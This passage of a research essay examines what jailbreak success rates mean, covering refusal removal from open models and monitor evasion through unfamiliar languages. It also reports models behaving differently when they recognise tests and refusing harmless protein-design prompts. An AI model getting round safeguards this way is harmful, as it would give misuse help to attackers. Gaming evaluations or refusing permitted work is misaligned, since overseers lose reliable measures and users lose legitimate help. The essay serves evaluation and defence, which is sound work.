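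But most of the details missing from the table wouldn't help an attacker. It's hard to see how anyone could exploit the number of requests in a test, the number of tries or the judge's error rate. MLCommons restricts its attack prompts to approved auditors but publishes all three.

Whether to publish results by topic is a harder question, because they show attackers where a product is weakest. A developer could reasonably delay publishing them until it has fixed the worst problems, and show them to outside assessors in the meantime.

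Developers also have a less respectable reason to leave out how hard they tested: the omission makes weak testing look like a safer model. A company that hires skilled attackers and gives them hundreds of tries will report a higher rate of harmful answers than one that barely tests its model. If neither describes its methods, the careful company looks worse. Publishing the number of tries allowed would protect the companies that test hardest, so they have an interest in making it standard.

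### A minimum list for every rate

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare only matching quantities, check that complying with the requests would really be harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. Taken together with the gaps in developers' cards, this suggests that every published rate needs at least these facts:

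- the product, its version, the date of the test and the interface, with a list of the safeguards that were on and any special treatment of the tester's account
- the number of harmful requests, their topics and languages, and whether the tester chose them because an earlier model had failed on them
- who or what carried out the attacks, which model they developed the attacks against, and whether the attacks adapted to replies
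- the number of tries per request, and whether the rate counts tries, requests or whole conversations
- the raw counts behind the percentage, including blocked and empty responses
- the rule for a harmful answer, the judge that applied it, and the judge's error rates on human-labelled answers from the same model
- a margin of error that allows for repeated or similar requests
- the rate on the same requests without an attack, and the share of harmless requests that the same system refuses
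- any changes since the last published test, with older models rerun on the new version.

Some published figures are less informative than they look because they omit the number of test cases. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That could describe a test with 100 cases and no failures, or one with 100,000 cases and 900 failures. The smaller test would be consistent with a true failure rate of more than 3%, while the larger one would put the rate close to 0.9%.

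## What do the remaining failures show about safety training?

Safety training is only one of the defences that affect a published attack success rate, so the rate alone can't show how well the training works. One product may fail on 2% of attacks because its model refuses nearly everything harmful. Another may fail equally often because a classifier blocks most attacks before they reach a poorly trained model. The second product would fail far more often if attackers got past its classifier.

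### Why trained refusals fail

*Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, gives the best-known explanations for these failures. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, for example by giving the model a role in which refusing would break its instructions. Whether the model refuses then depends on which goal its training made stronger.

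The other explanation is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the text a model learnt from beforehand. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual encoding or a rarely used language without having learnt to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 that succeeded on every request in a set drawn from the developers' own red teaming. The ideas are therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but it is harder to tell whether they correctly explain them, because an attack can work for a reason its designer didn't have in mind. Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not by itself solve either problem.

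In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues trace much of the weakness to the first few tokens of the answer. They compared open models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of those tokens. When they forced models without safety training to begin their answers with a standard refusal phrase, these models became nearly as safe as the trained ones. If they are right, training mainly teaches a model to start a refusal, and the rest follows because text that begins as a refusal normally continues as one. An attack that gets past the opening would then meet little further resistance.

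Qi and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training a model on answers that start to comply and then turn into refusals. The model resisted several kinds of attack better. This is stronger evidence for the suspected cause than a successful attack would be, because they changed that cause and the problem shrank.

### Do the explanations fit newer models?

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 bear on these explanations, although they were designed to measure something else. If mismatched generalisation explains the failures, disguising the text of a request should work well. But in Franco's test, fixed disguises almost always failed against Claude Opus 4.8, while cover stories did much better. Opus 4.8 doesn't appear on Anthropic's list of models with cyberattack classifiers, so training probably explains more of its resistance than it would for Fable 5. That training now seems to cover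 at least those particular disguises.

The evidence from other languages is mixed. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, open models complied with plain harmful requests more often in Korean than in English, but closed models complied less often in Korean. Mismatched generalisation predicts the result for open models, assuming that their safety training contained less Korean than English, but not the result for closed models.

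Competing objectives could explain why cover stories still work, since a cover story gives the model a legitimate-sounding reason to help. Role-play and template attacks were also the most successful in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark. A developer can add more languages and encodings to the training data, but can't remove the goal of following instructions without making the model useless. Competing objectives may therefore be harder to fix than gaps in the training data.

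The explanation based on opening words fits some newer failures less well. In some of Franco's successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, the model refused at the start but still went on to give a harmful answer. This is still compatible with the broader claim that training affects the opening most. Many frontier models now also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first words the user sees may come long after the first words the model produced. An experiment on such a model would have to examine the reasoning as well.

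### Which part of the system refused?

Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks to a product. A classifier that screens inputs blocks 80, and the model gives one harmful answer to the other 20. If b is the share blocked and f is the failure rate on the attacks that reach the model, then

$$\text{system's rate} = (1-b)\,f = 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.01.$$

The system fails 1% of the time, and the model fails on 5% of the attacks it sees. Neither figure shows how the model would have responded to the 80 attacks that the classifier blocked. It might have refused them all or answered them all, so its failure rate without the classifier could be anywhere from 1% to 81%. Estimating that rate at 5% assumes that the blocked attacks were no more dangerous than the rest, but the classifier presumably blocked them because they looked worse.

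When a classifier that screens outputs blocks a harmful answer, the model has already failed to refuse, so these blocks show more about training than blocks made before the model answers. A log that records every block and whether it happened before or after the model wrote its answer would therefore narrow the range of estimates for how often the model fails to refuse.

Outside testers can recover part of this information. For its Safety Index, Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. The open-weight models in the index run without safety classifiers, so their refusals must come from the models. For closed models, the separation depends on whether the API marks its blocks clearly. If a filter returns an ordinary sentence of apology, testers could easily mistake it for a refusal by the model.

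*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology research using 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task, but the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. None of the prompts is a jailbreak. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the four Claude models refused every prompt in the most dangerous group.

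Weidener and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's whole access path, meaning the model and any filters around it, rather than to training alone. They note that their judges gave safety policy as the main reason for 2,218 of the Claude models' 2,223 refusals, and take this as a sign of a few standard refusal templates. This is weak evidence for a filter, because the judges could easily give the same label to a refusal the model wrote itself.

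Their comparison of successive Claude versions is more informative. They ran each prompt five times with some randomness in the model's word choice, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still made the same decision in 697 of 703 paired trials. Opus 4.7 then began to refuse 23 more prompts, with 112 new refusals out of a possible 115 across the five runs. A shared filter that changed between versions would produce decisions this consistent, but similar training data could too. Weidener and colleagues are therefore right that settling the question requires separate results for the API and the model.

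### The same model with and without safety training

Removing the classifiers isn't enough to isolate the effect of safety training. A model might still refuse a request partly because of its general training, or give a harmless answer because it doesn't know the harmful one. A tester needs to compare the same model with and without safety training, using the same requests and judge. Developers can do this if they keep a "helpful-only" version, which has learnt to follow instructions but not to refuse. Outsiders can only approximate the comparison by taking an open-weight model and removing its tendency to refuse.

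*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from FAR.AI, removes refusals from two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, either through a small amount of further training or by editing the weights directly. It then measures the models' knowledge and whether they comply with harmful requests.

For knowledge, it uses nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which are related to weapons and attacks but harmless in themselves. It takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability, so a refusal can't hide what the model knows. For willingness, Dombrowski and colleagues had a language model write 1,111 open-ended harmful questions on the same three subjects, and used the StrongREJECT judge to decide whether each answer complied. They multiply the two results:

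$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}.$$

The safety gap is the difference between this product after and before removal. These are the biology results for five Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

| | As released | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, smallest to largest model | about 55% to 85% | about the same |
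| Compliance with harmful questions | usually below 5% | up to 95% |
| Product of the two | usually below 0.05 | rises with model size |

Safety training evidently greatly reduces how often these models answer plain harmful questions, but it leaves their knowledge almost untouched. The gap between a released model and the same model with its refusals removed therefore grows as models learn more. If removing refusals raised compliance to 95% for both the smallest and the largest model, the product of compliance and knowledge would be about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. For most of the released models, this product stayed close to zero at every size, so a test with refusals in place would have missed the difference. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often even before its refusals were removed.

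The 95% probably overstates how often a model that had never had safety training would comply, because training a model on harmful answers teaches it to give them as well as undoing its refusals. This further training also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 points, so some of the harmful answers may have become less useful too. Removing refusals by editing the weights had little effect on quality.

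The product is also a rough measure of danger. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing. At 95% compliance, its "effective dangerous capability" would be 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the product may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used in their place. They also tested only two model families, whose developers had used fairly limited safeguards.

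Because the harmful questions were plain, the figure of less than 5% isn't an attack success rate. But the same method could put jailbreaks on a useful scale. Suppose a model complies with 5% of plain requests, with 50% under a jailbreak, and with 95% after someone has removed its refusals. The jailbreak then recovers half of what safety training had suppressed:

$$\frac{50-5}{95-5} = 0.5.$$

A second model might also comply with 50% of harmful requests under the jailbreak, but with only 60% after its safety training is removed. If it again complied with 5% of plain requests, the jailbreak would have undone 82% of its safety training, even though both models have the same attack success rate. Developers could publish this percentage for closed models without releasing the helpful-only version.

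For open-weight models, it also matters how hard the refusals are to remove. CTC West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, proposes measuring this as part of the testing before a developer releases a model's weights. The measurements above assume that somebody has already removed the refusals, so they don't show how hard that is to do.

### Does recognising a test change the result?

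A model might refuse more often if a prompt looks like part of a test. Suppose it recognises half of the requests in a benchmark as tests, and gives harmful answers to 1% of those and 5% of the others. The tester would report a harmful answer rate of 3%, while an attacker whose messages looked like ordinary use would succeed 5% of the time.

Treating a request as a test could also make a model answer more freely, because the harm would seem hypothetical. The benchmark would then overstate the failure rate in ordinary use.

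A small experiment shows that mentioning research can change how often models refuse, although it used older models and a harmless task. The forum post *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more on a harmless task* describes running the same 100 items three times on four models. Adding the phrase increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave degraded or partial answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. The models may have reacted to the word "safety" rather than to any sign of a test.

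Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative wordings of the system prompt on 36 of their test prompts and found that this change alone greatly affected how often some models refused. The overall refusal rates of three models, from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, varied by between 26.7 and 86.7 percentage points, compared with at most 6.7 points for the two Claude models. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on harmless prompts still ranged from 41.7% to 61.7%, depending on the wording. Its overall rate varied less because it refused all of the riskier prompts under every wording.

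Neither experiment shows whether models refuse *harmful* requests more often when they recognise a test. To find out, a tester could write each harmful request in two versions, one like a benchmark item and one like ordinary use. People would have to check that both versions asked for equally harmful help, since realistic details can also make a request more persuasive. Any difference in refusal rates would also need to persist with the classifiers off, because a classifier might recognise benchmark items that the model doesn't.

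### A limit, or gaps that training can close?

A low but non-zero rate of harmful answers is compatible with two views of safety training. One is that training has a structural limit, so some failures will remain however much training a developer does. The other is that the failures come from gaps in what the training covered, which targeted work can close.

The main evidence for a structural limit is that harmful knowledge survives safety training. Besides the toolkit results, *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) obtained harmful content in all 15 of its categories from each of 23 frontier models, and concluded that models keep the ability to produce it, which they learn before safety training. But the surviving knowledge shows only that failures remain possible, not how often they happen, since a model could keep the knowledge and reveal it only once in a million attempts.

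A better argument that safety training has a limit is that some harmful requests are indistinguishable from legitimate ones. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about a software flaw, and ten of them intend to exploit it. A model given only the text can't refuse those ten without also refusing the other 990. More training wouldn't help it tell them apart, but checking who the users are might.

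Moving the boundary between refusal and help can make a model refuse harmless requests, as Weidener and colleagues saw with Opus 4.7. Of the 23 prompts it newly refused, 21 concerned harmless human proteins. Earlier versions already refused all of the most dangerous prompts, so the change brought no gain on those.

Training against one kind of attack can also leave a model more vulnerable to another. The small Qwen3 model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested became easier to break by gradient search after extra safety training. One small open model isn't enough to show that every safety improvement has this effect, but if every improvement did, the overall rate of harmful answers might never approach zero.

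The uneven failures support the other view. In Franco's test, tree search against Opus 4.8 succeeded about four times as often on child safety as on privacy. A limit that affected all refusals equally would not produce such a difference, although it might arise if some topics were harder to judge or less well covered by filters. Attacks that disguised the text also did poorly, which suggests that developers can largely close a known gap.

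Developers can change the aim of safety training as well as its coverage. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published with GPT-5 in August 2025, describes a method that trains a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits instead of refusing outright. One of its examples is a question about the energy needed to light a firework, which could come from someone planning a display or someone building a bomb. In tests of its own method, OpenAI reports that it improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal-based training, especially on questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. If so, the conflict between competing objectives comes partly from how developers set up the training.

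In a more recent case, SecureBio found that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI appeared to close this gap within weeks, but the versions shared one underlying checkpoint, so the fix may have come from something other than retraining.

Gaps in coverage explain the size and unevenness of current rates better than a structural limit does. The limit probably matters more as the rate falls, because a larger share of the requests that still succeed are ones a legitimate user might also send. A developer could check this by repeatedly training one model on its known failures and then testing it, without classifiers, against attackers who hadn't contributed to the training. If the rate kept falling without the model refusing more harmless requests, the remaining failures would mostly be gaps. If it levelled off while the failures moved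 to new topics or kinds of attack, a limit would be more likely.

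## Do capability or safety spending bring the rate down?

If targeted work can close the gaps that cause most failures, someone has to pay for that work, unless more capable models close the gaps by themselves. A more capable model should be better at recognising what a user really wants, so its refusals might improve without extra safety effort. The evidence for this is mixed, and weakest for attacks by skilled people. The evidence that targeted defences work is stronger, but developers publish too little about costs for outsiders to calculate how much a given amount of safety spending lowers the rate of harmful answers.

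### Correlating safety scores with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out a test of whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides general ability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

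They then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. An invented example with five models shows how it works:

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | d² |
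|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders would give 1, opposite orders −1, and unrelated orders a value close to 0.

These are some of the real correlations. Ren and colleagues converted every score so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
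|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GCG | Resisting gradient-search jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting templates written by people | −0.31 |
| TAP | Resisting tree-search jailbreaks | −0.43 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

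Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A developer could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work. The researchers call this "safetywashing".

A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is still an improvement. But they argue that if ordinary scaling will improve a property anyway, safety researchers should probably put their effort elsewhere. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

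Jailbreak tests are much less open to safetywashing, because training a bigger model did not raise the score. If anything, the more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak. That result is uncertain because, with only 26 models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation under the tree-search attack runs from about −0.7 to just below zero, and the intervals for the other two attacks include zero. Also, the smallest model had only half a billion parameters, and it may have failed to give harmful answers because it could hardly give useful answers to anything.

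### A weak link among frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers newer models, released up to October 2025. It plots each model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against how well the model resisted attacks from a public competition the institute ran with Gray Swan. More capable models tended to resist slightly better (R² = 0.097).

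R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit to the other explains. Predicting each model's robustness from its GPQA score would give a squared error only 9.7% smaller than guessing the average every time. The corresponding correlation is the square root, about 0.31. That estimate is imprecise, because with 20 models its 95% interval would run from roughly −0.15 to 0.66.

The competition also measured failures other than harmful answers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, gives the example of an attacker who got an assistant to look up and reveal another patient's medical records. Capability might matter more, or less, in a test limited to harmful requests.

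A weak correlation could also hide a real effect if capable models happened to have poor defences for other reasons. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that greater capability could make some attacks easier. If a model understands a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not, an attacker can use that language or encoding to get past the monitor. A developer that upgrades the model but not the monitor may therefore end up with a less secure product.

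In December 2026, Artificial Analysis published charts that plot its Safety Index, and the refusal rate alone, against its measure of intelligence. The charts cover newer models, but they can't isolate the effect of capability because only the closed models have their filters running. If those models are also more capable, safety will appear to rise with intelligence even if capability has no effect on refusals. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, and more capable models may be better at recognising these. Plotting only the open-weight models would remove the difference in filters, but not the differences in how their developers trained them.

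### Capable attackers

Capability also helps attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. To stop 22 open-weight models from refusing to act as attackers, they first trained them on about 1,500 harmful examples. The 29 targets ranged from small Llama models to OpenAI's o3. For each pair, the researchers ran up to four automated attacks, including PAIR and tree search, on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 tries per request. They kept the result of the most successful attack.

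An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Success correlated most strongly with scores on the exam's social-science sections, such as psychology, and less strongly with scores on science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuading a model draws on some of the same abilities as persuading a person.

Success against a given target depended on the gap between the two models. If a and t are the attacker's and target's exam scores as fractions, the gap is

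$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and the median curve across targets is

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

ASR here is the share of requests that the attacker breaks. The curve gives these rates for two scores:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted share of requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 85% | 5% |
| 85% | 62% | 80% |
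| 85% | 85% | 31% |

A target whose score improves from 62% to 85% becomes much harder for the old attacker to break, but if the attacker improves by the same amount, the predicted rate returns to 31%. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Even so, each better open-weight model gives attackers a better tool against products already on the market.

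This strengthens the doubt about Franco's results for Claude Fable 5.1, which faced a newer attacker than Fable 5 did.

Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger link between a target's capability and its robustness (R² = 0.83) than the UK institute did. Several differences could explain this. Their targets covered a much wider range of ability, which usually strengthens a correlation, and they gave every target the same safety instructions. Their attackers were models of limited ability, whereas the institute's data came from people competing for prizes.

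Panfilov and colleagues also left four early Llama models out of the 0.83 figure because these were far more robust than their exam scores predicted. They think the reason was unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. Leaving out the models with the heaviest safety training makes capability look more important than it is. The excluded models are better evidence for safety effort than for capability, since they were weak models with strong safety training that resisted much stronger attackers.

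Ren and colleagues found a weak tendency for more capable models to be easier to jailbreak, but the paper cites them as finding the opposite. The confusion may have arisen because Ren and colleagues scored failed attacks instead of successful ones.

Capability also makes a successful jailbreak more useful to the attacker, because stronger models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measures this loss on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30% to 40% on average, depending on the benchmark. Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 0% to 25% when using its maximum amount of reasoning. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on all five benchmarks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore give attackers very different amounts of help.

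### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best evidence that targeted safety work helps is an increase in the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute tested two unnamed systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

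Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, gave two further comparisons:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful topics against biology | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

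The institute attributes the improvement to extra safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks. According to Davies, the gains came mainly from companies investing in particular defences rather than from smarter models.

The fortyfold figure overstates the change in one respect. The expert used a jailbreak that was already public against the first system, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it, while the second system needed a new one. The figure also compares only one result per system, and the two systems may have come from different developers. But the institute's testers had presumably become more skilled in the meantime, which would make the true improvement larger.

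The second row of the table is better evidence about the cause. It compares two topics within the same model, so a difference in general capability can't explain why biology took about 30 times as long. The obvious explanation is the extra defences developers had put around biology. But the topics also differ in other ways. Fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask about making a pathogen more dangerous than about a topic such as fraud, so a developer can block biology requests more aggressively without annoying many users.

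None of these results shows that spending can protect a model completely, and the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The institute also didn't measure spending. It inferred effort from its work with the companies and from the defences they had added. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the extra seven hours cost a developer $100,000 or $100 million.

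### What classifiers cost and what they stop

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one kind of defence, classifiers that screen what goes into Claude and what comes out. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples from it to train the classifiers. A developer can adapt the method to a new topic by rewriting the list.

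The first version of the classifiers was secure but unusable. Of the 405 people invited to attack it, about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They were offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the classifiers would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai.

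Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper and less cautious version, this time to block help with chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks that differed from those used in training. These were the results:

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | under 5% |
| Extra refusals on claude.ai | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% |

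The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals. The increase was more noticeable on harmless questions about chemistry.

Another of their experiments compared the classifiers with safety training on a sample of prompts from the human red teaming. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. An input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The participants had written these prompts to get past a protected model, so they are a hard test of safety training. Many participants had reworded their questions until they were nearly harmless, which is probably why even the model without safety training rarely gave a harmful answer.

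A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had found universal jailbreaks for the earlier design. They tried three replacements. The first, an "exchange" classifier, reads an answer together with the preceding conversation, which makes disguised answers easier to spot. The second saves money by using a small classifier to screen all traffic and sending only the suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to a larger one.

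The third is the production system. It replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The model already computes this activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Red-team queries | High-risk breaks | Production traffic refused |
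|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

A break counts as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Red teamers found one break in the production system during an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find.

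The 3.5% is relative to the cost of the previous classifiers, not the cost of running the model. If those classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as Sharma and colleagues' version did, the new system would add about 0.8%. A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million requests, and some of those refusals are presumably correct.

The fall in cost is much more certain than the gain in security. The production system had about a quarter as many breaks per query as the previous generation, but that figure is based on one break in the new system and 13 in the old. If both systems had the same true rate, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the model being protected and, for the later systems, the questions and the rewards. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal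 jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed a lot of work and automated tools to do so.

These results suggest that more spending does not always bring a lower rate. The production system uses a small fraction of its predecessor's computing power and appears to be at least as secure. Most of the gain came from research that made each unit of computing power more effective. A developer that reported only the running cost of its safeguards would have appeared to be cutting back on safety.

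The figures also cover only the weapons-related topics in the constitutions. These classifiers would do little or nothing against requests for help with fraud or harassment. Anthropic designed the tests and chose the standard for success, so results from an outside tester using the same questions would be useful.

### What developers disclose about spending

Anthropic's papers give a few figures for the money, hours and computing power spent. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 in their red-teaming programme, or about $20 per estimated hour. This is far below what most security experts charge, because many participants earned little or nothing. The $95,000 is also only a small part of the defence's cost, which includes the salaries of the people who built the classifiers, the computing power for generating data and training, and the expense of running the system.

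Figures for safety training are even harder to find. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the computing power used for safety training might predict a model's robustness better than its exam scores do, but they note that developers rarely disclose it. The hours and prompts that developers report for outside red teaming measure how hard they tested a product, not how much they spent protecting it.

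Even if a developer published its safety budget, it would need to define what counts as safety spending. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model both more helpful and less harmful, so a developer could count all of the cost as safety spending or almost none of it. It might also include research on risks unrelated to jailbreaks. Two developers with identical programmes could therefore report safety budgets that differ several-fold.

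### Does large investment "still leave this gap open"?

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco concludes that "the scale of safety investment that still leaves this gap open" is a reason for concern, but the study gives no figure for that investment. It also describes the three Claude models as among the most heavily safety-trained ever deployed, without comparing their training with that of other developers' models. Attacks still succeeded against all three models, so a gap remained, but the results can't show that it is surprisingly large for the amount spent.

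To judge whether capability or safety spending lowers the rate, a reader would need to know what the rate would have been without it. Suppose two developers each spend $50 million and end up with a rate of 5%. If the first started at 80% and the second at 6%, the first has prevented most of the harmful answers and the second has achieved very little, but testing only the finished models would not show the difference. In Sharma and colleagues' test, classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%, yet someone who saw only the final rate might conclude that the defence had failed.

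Models may also fail most where developers spent least. In Franco's test, Fable 5.1 did well on cybersecurity, where Anthropic runs dedicated classifiers, and much worse on white-collar crime and psychological manipulation. If Anthropic put most of its effort into weapons and cyberattacks, these results would reflect its priorities more than the limits of spending. Anthropic would still be responsible for the weak areas, but spending more on them might work well.

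Some developers may be able to reduce the rate of harmful answers fairly cheaply. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a company that falls short of FAR.AI's minimal standard could copy defences that other developers already run. The leading developers already have those defences and would probably have to pay more for each further reduction.

### Data that would show the return on spending

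Estimating the effect of spending would require the rate of harmful answers and the cost for each model and topic. The rate should come from the same attackers with the same budget each time, and the cost should be broken down into safety training, classifiers, monitoring and red teaming. The data would also need to include the share of harmless requests that each model refused.

With enough records, a researcher could fit a model such as

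$$\ln\frac{r_{md}}{1-r_{md}} = \alpha_m + \beta_d - \gamma \ln S_{md}.$$

Here r<sub>md</sub> is the attack success rate for model m on topic d, and S<sub>md</sub> is what the developer spent on defending that model on that topic. The term α<sub>m</sub> covers everything that affects a model equally on all topics, including its general capability, and β<sub>d</sub> covers how hard a topic is to defend on any model. The term γ is the return on spending. If γ were 0.5, spending ten times as much would multiply the odds of a successful attack by about 0.32, so a rate of 10% would fall to about 3.4%.

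A correlation between spending and harmful-answer rates in past data could still mislead. Developers spend most on the topics that worry them most, and they may increase spending on a model because testers have just broken it. High spending would then coincide with high rates, and the defences would look ineffective even if they worked. Spending is also hard to attribute to a single model, since one classifier may protect several.

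A developer could avoid much of this by recording the cost of a new defence and having the same testers attack the same model with the defence on and off, without telling them which version they faced. A topic the defence doesn't cover would serve as a control. Outside assessors could see the spending figures in confidence and publish only the change in the harmful-answer rate per million dollars spent, which would reveal little to competitors or attackers.

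Anthropic has published part of such a curve. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms. More training data helped too. Adding the price of each classifier to those results would show roughly where the returns begin to shrink.

The calculation should also include the attacker's time and computing power. Panfilov and colleagues cite a study of adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on attacks against it. In that study, Howe and colleagues concluded that attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. If that also held for classifiers, a developer would have to keep increasing its spending to hold the rate steady. The rise in attack time from 10 minutes to 7 hours suggests that it may not hold for biology, but settling the question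 would also require knowing how much the defender spent.

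## What does a test result imply about harm in real use?

A developer deciding whether to pay for another defence needs some idea of how much harm the remaining failures do. That depends on how many harmful answers people actually get (frequency) and how much damage each answer helps someone do (severity). An attack success rate is one of the numbers needed to estimate frequency, but it is of very little use for estimating severity.

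### From a rate to a number of answers

Take an invented chatbot that handles 100 million interactions a day and fails on 5% of attacks. Multiplying those two figures gives 5 million harmful answers a day, but that treats every user as an attacker. If one interaction in 10,000 is an attack, the result is

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.05 = 500.$$

Ordinary users sometimes get harmful answers too. If N is the number of interactions, a the share that are attacks, s the attack success rate and r the rate of harmful answers in all other use, the daily total is

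$$H = N\,[\,a s + (1-a)\,r\,].$$

A jailbreak test measures only s, the attack success rate. If r, the rate of harmful answers in ordinary use, were one in 100,000, ordinary use would produce about 1,000 harmful answers a day, compared with about 500 from attacks. Halving s would then cut the daily total by only a sixth, from 1,500 to 1,250.

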